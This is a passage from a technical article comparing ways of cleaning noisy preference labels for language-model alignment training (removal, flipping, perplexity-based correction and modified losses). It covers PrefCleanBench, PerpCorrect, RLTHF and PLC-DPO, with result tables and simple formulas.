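The final scorer is also a reward model, so a dataset that six reward models have filtered may simply teach a model to write responses that reward models score highly. Yeh and Li checked the results with two more reward models and found a similar pattern, although one of the two scored the model trained on the original UltraFeedback slightly higher than any model trained on a cleaned version.

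GPT-4o's verdicts are more independent of the committee. Removal by majority vote had win-tie rates of 65% to 77%, but counting ties as successes inflates these rates. If two equally good models tie on a fifth of the prompts, each has a win-tie rate of 60%. On UltraFeedback, every method scored at least 58%, including those that lowered the average reward. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

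Nobody knows the true labels for these datasets, so PrefCleanBench cannot show how many of the flagged labels were wrong. It also has no control that removes the same number of comparisons at random. The missing control matters because keeping only 6,000 prompts, without checking any labels, improved the HH-RLHF score. Using fewer prompts also cut DPO training from about 2,500 updates to fewer than 100, so some of the gain may have come from training less.

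Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, included the missing control. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and kept the comparisons with the largest difference between the two scores. They then trained new models on these comparisons and on random samples of the same size. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the dataset's chosen ones, using the best sample size for each method:

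| Model | All data | Random sample | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

Training on less data does not explain these gains, but removing wrong labels may not explain them either. The filter removes pairs whose two responses have similar reward model scores, regardless of which scored higher, so a pair stays in the dataset even when the response labeled worse scores much higher. In the fifth of the data with the smallest score differences, GPT-4's choice matched the original label less than half the time, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest.

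### Why removing usually beats flipping

Five of PrefCleanBench's methods have both a removal and a flipping version, and removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons between them. Yeh and Li point out that flipping corrects only labels recorded the wrong way round. It cannot help when both responses are harmful, as in the burglary example.

The researchers also read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept prompts usually had a clear instruction or question. Many of the flagged ones were greetings, vague questions or requests with missing information, such as one for product descriptions that gave no product data. The responses to these were often generic or made up. Some flagged labels were correct, so flipping them added new errors.

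A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share q of the flagged labels is wrong. The share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones is then

1 − 2q if the developer keeps the labels, and 2q − 1 if the developer flips them

Suppose 30% of the flagged preference labels are wrong. Keeping them all leaves a net signal of 0.4 in the right direction (0.7 correct minus 0.3 wrong). Removing them leaves a net signal of 0, and flipping them all gives 0.4 in the wrong direction. Flipping therefore helps only when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong.

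By the same calculation, removal is never better than both alternatives. If removal works best in practice, many of the flagged comparisons must either be bad training data whichever response is labeled as better, or involve responses so close in quality that they mostly add noise. Both explanations fit what Yeh and Li found when they read the examples.

In their experiment, a mistaken flip also harms training twice. Because the SFT stage uses the chosen responses, the model first learns to write the worse response and then learns in DPO to prefer it.

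None of this fully explains the fall to 3.179 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Removing only the comparisons that all six models voted against lowered the score almost as far, to 3.273. Yet removing all those that a majority voted against, which include the same comparisons, raised it to 8.478. Small changes to a dataset of harmful prompts may determine whether a model learns to refuse or to comply. Whatever the cause, the fall on this one dataset is weak evidence against flipping.

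Yeh and Li's explanation for why the committee beat GPT-4o is also doubtful. They say that when both responses are harmful, a single judge must pick one and so keeps about half of these comparisons, while mixed votes from a committee make removal more likely. But if six models voted at random, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these comparisons than a single judge. The committee may have done better because its members' quirks partly cancel out, or because its preferences are closer to those of the final scorer.

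### Cleaning compared with a modified loss

Yeh and Li also trained Llama3-8B with seven other losses, on the original data and after removal by majority vote. These are the average rewards before and after cleaning for DPO, rDPO (which corrects for an assumed flip rate) and IPO:

| Loss | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.001 → 7.287 | 4.109 → 4.253 | 6.318 → 8.478 | 6.509 → 6.834 |
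| rDPO | 4.240 → 5.390 | 3.656 → 3.789 | 4.900 → 6.036 | 5.811 → 6.155 |
| IPO | 5.570 → 6.495 | 3.424 → 3.715 | 4.805 → 7.209 | 6.581 → 6.760 |

When trained on the original data, rDPO, a noise-robust loss, scored below DPO on all four datasets. Cleaning improved rDPO, but not enough to match DPO trained on the original data. Cleaning raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of eight losses and four datasets, so it still seems to be needed with a noise-robust loss.

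The comparison is probably unfair to rDPO. Yeh and Li list one set of training settings for all the losses and give no flip rate for rDPO. DPO beat every other loss on the original versions of three datasets, which suggests that the settings suited DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues, who tuned the flip rate, found that rDPO did better than DPO on HH-RLHF.

### Correcting labels with perplexity

PerpCorrect, a method that flips suspect labels, did much better than modified losses in a test with known errors. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, start from the idea that a well-trained model should find a good response more probable than a bad one. For each comparison they calculate

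PPLDiff = log PPL(x, y_c) − log PPL(x, y_r)

where PPL is the perplexity of the prompt and response together. If the chosen response has a perplexity of 12 and the rejected one 8, PPLDiff is 0.41. A high value means that the model finds the chosen response less likely, so the label may be flipped.

An ordinary model gives similar values for correct and flipped labels, so the method first trains a helper model to separate them:

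1. Train the helper with DPO on about 50 comparisons that people have checked.
2. Calculate PPLDiff for the whole dataset and fit two bell curves to the results, one for correct labels and one for flipped labels.
3. Add the comparisons with the lowest values to the helper's training data, along with those with the highest values after flipping their labels. Train again and repeat, adding more each time.
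4. Flip every label whose PPLDiff is above the point where the two curves cross.

The curves have the same width s and are centred at −m and m. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, they cross at

PPLDiff = (s²/2m) · log[(1 − ε)/ε]

This is above zero when ε is below one half, so the method requires stronger evidence to flip a label when errors are rare.

Kong and colleagues flipped labels at random in HH_Golden, where the better response is usually obvious, and in OASST1, a harder set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The table shows accuracy on test comparisons, for Llama-2-7B on HH_Golden and the smaller phi-2 on OASST1:

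| Method | HH_Golden, 10% flipped | HH_Golden, 40% flipped | OASST1, 10% flipped | OASST1, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| cDPO | 96.0% | 65.6% | 67.3% | 49.2% |
| rDPO | 96.7% | 90.5% | 64.0% | 45.2% |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5% | 94.9% | 71.3% | 68.5% |

Once PerpCorrect had cleaned the data, modifying the loss added little. With 40% of HH_Golden's labels flipped, rDPO scored 95.7% after PerpCorrect, while cDPO scored 88.4%, well below plain DPO. cDPO's label smoothing presumably shrinks the margins for no benefit when few wrong labels remain.

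PerpCorrect roughly doubled the total running time, from 12 hours to 24. It also relies on checked comparisons. With 40% of labels flipped, increasing their number from 10 to 50 raised accuracy from 81.4% to 95.4%. The main limitation is that every added error was a random label flip, the easiest kind to correct. Real datasets also contain bad prompts and pairs of bad responses, which flipping labels does not fix.

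### Flipping a quarter of HH-RLHF

Evidence on natural errors comes from *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which studies how to combine labels from GPT-4o with a small number from people. While preparing the data, the team trained a reward model on the original human labels and flipped every label with a negative margin, meaning that the model scored the rejected response above the preferred one. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

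They then trained a Qwen2.5-3B model with DPO on each version of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the SFT model on about 4,000 prompts. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, a gain too large to be sampling error. On TL;DR, the win rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%, which could be chance.

The rest of the study used the flipped labels as the correct human labels, which weakens its main claim that people need to label only 6% to 7% of the data. A reward model had already made these labels more consistent, so other reward models could learn them more easily. The study's final reward model agreed with 91.8% of the HH-RLHF test labels, although Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had agreed with each other only about 63% of the time.

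### When flipping is likely to work

These results conflict less with PrefCleanBench than they seem to. Both studies show that flipping labels can be better than leaving errors in place, but neither compares flipping with removal. PrefCleanBench also found that flipping by majority vote helped on HH-RLHF, raising the average reward from 6.001 to 7.010, but did harm on the other three datasets.

How often a dataset's labels are wrong may explain the difference. If a committee flags a share s of the wrong labels and a share f of the correct ones, the share of its flags that are right is

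q = sε / [sε + f(1 − ε)]

Suppose a committee flags 80% of the wrong labels in a dataset and 10% of the correct ones. If 25% of the labels are wrong, 73% of the flags are right, so flipping the flagged labels helps. If only 5% of the labels are wrong, 30% of the flags are right, and flipping would introduce more errors than it corrects.

How to treat a suspect label also depends on how strong the evidence against it is. Wang and colleagues' check of HH-RLHF with GPT-4 suggests that a very negative margin is good evidence of a wrong label, while a margin near zero is not. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, making the flipped labels more clearly wrong raised the share of flags that were right from 83% to 94%. A sensible policy is therefore to flip the labels with the strongest evidence against them, remove the doubtful comparisons and keep the rest. RLTHF similarly flips the most suspect labels,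 sends the next most suspect to people, and leaves many uncertain comparisons out of the next round of training.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (*PLC-DPO*, 2026) argue that removing suspect comparisons wastes information that flipping could recover. Their method makes the choice during training. For comparisons that look like ties, it adds a loss of log(1 + e^|h|), which is smallest when the margin h is zero and so discourages a strong preference either way. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against plain DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. However, it did not single out the flipped labels in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so its success may not come from sorting comparisons more accurately.

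There is less evidence that a mix of flipping faulty labels and deleting comparisons improves real data. When Song and colleagues did this to HH-RLHF, overall accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points.

### What cleaning can remove by mistake

Cleaning takes a moderate amount of time and money. Having GPT-4o judge all of HH-RLHF costs about $350. Scoring it with the six reward models takes up to 6 hours on four H200 GPUs, compared with up to 3.5 hours for SFT and DPO together. A developer has to clean each dataset only once, however many models they train on it.

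Cleaning does more harm when it removes unusual prompts, on which reward models are probably less reliable. Song and colleagues protect a comparison from deletion if it is among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other comparison. Removing greetings and vague requests may also be a mistake, since real users send them. For example, a request for product descriptions that gives no product data could teach a model to ask for the missing details, if one of the two responses does so.

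Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may also remove minority views. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between responses A and B, suppose cleaning removes half of the labels for B. A then wins 75% of the remaining comparisons, and the best-fitting reward margin rises from 0.41 to 1.10. With β at 0.1, DPO would multiply the odds of A over B by about 59,000 instead of 58. Lin and colleagues' models got worse when they kept less than half of HH-RLHF, which may be an example of this problem. They attribute the decline to an oversimplified set of preferences.

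Judge models and reward models have biases too, including towards long or heavily formatted answers. A committee gives limited protection because its members may share these biases. Three of PrefCleanBench's six reward models are based on Gemma 2 27B, and the other three on Llama 3 models. In the earlier example, hurried annotators correctly chose a short, good answer over a long, poor one in 46% of the labels. A committee that was also biased towards length would flag exactly those labels, and removing them would leave a dataset in which the long, poor answer is always marked as better.
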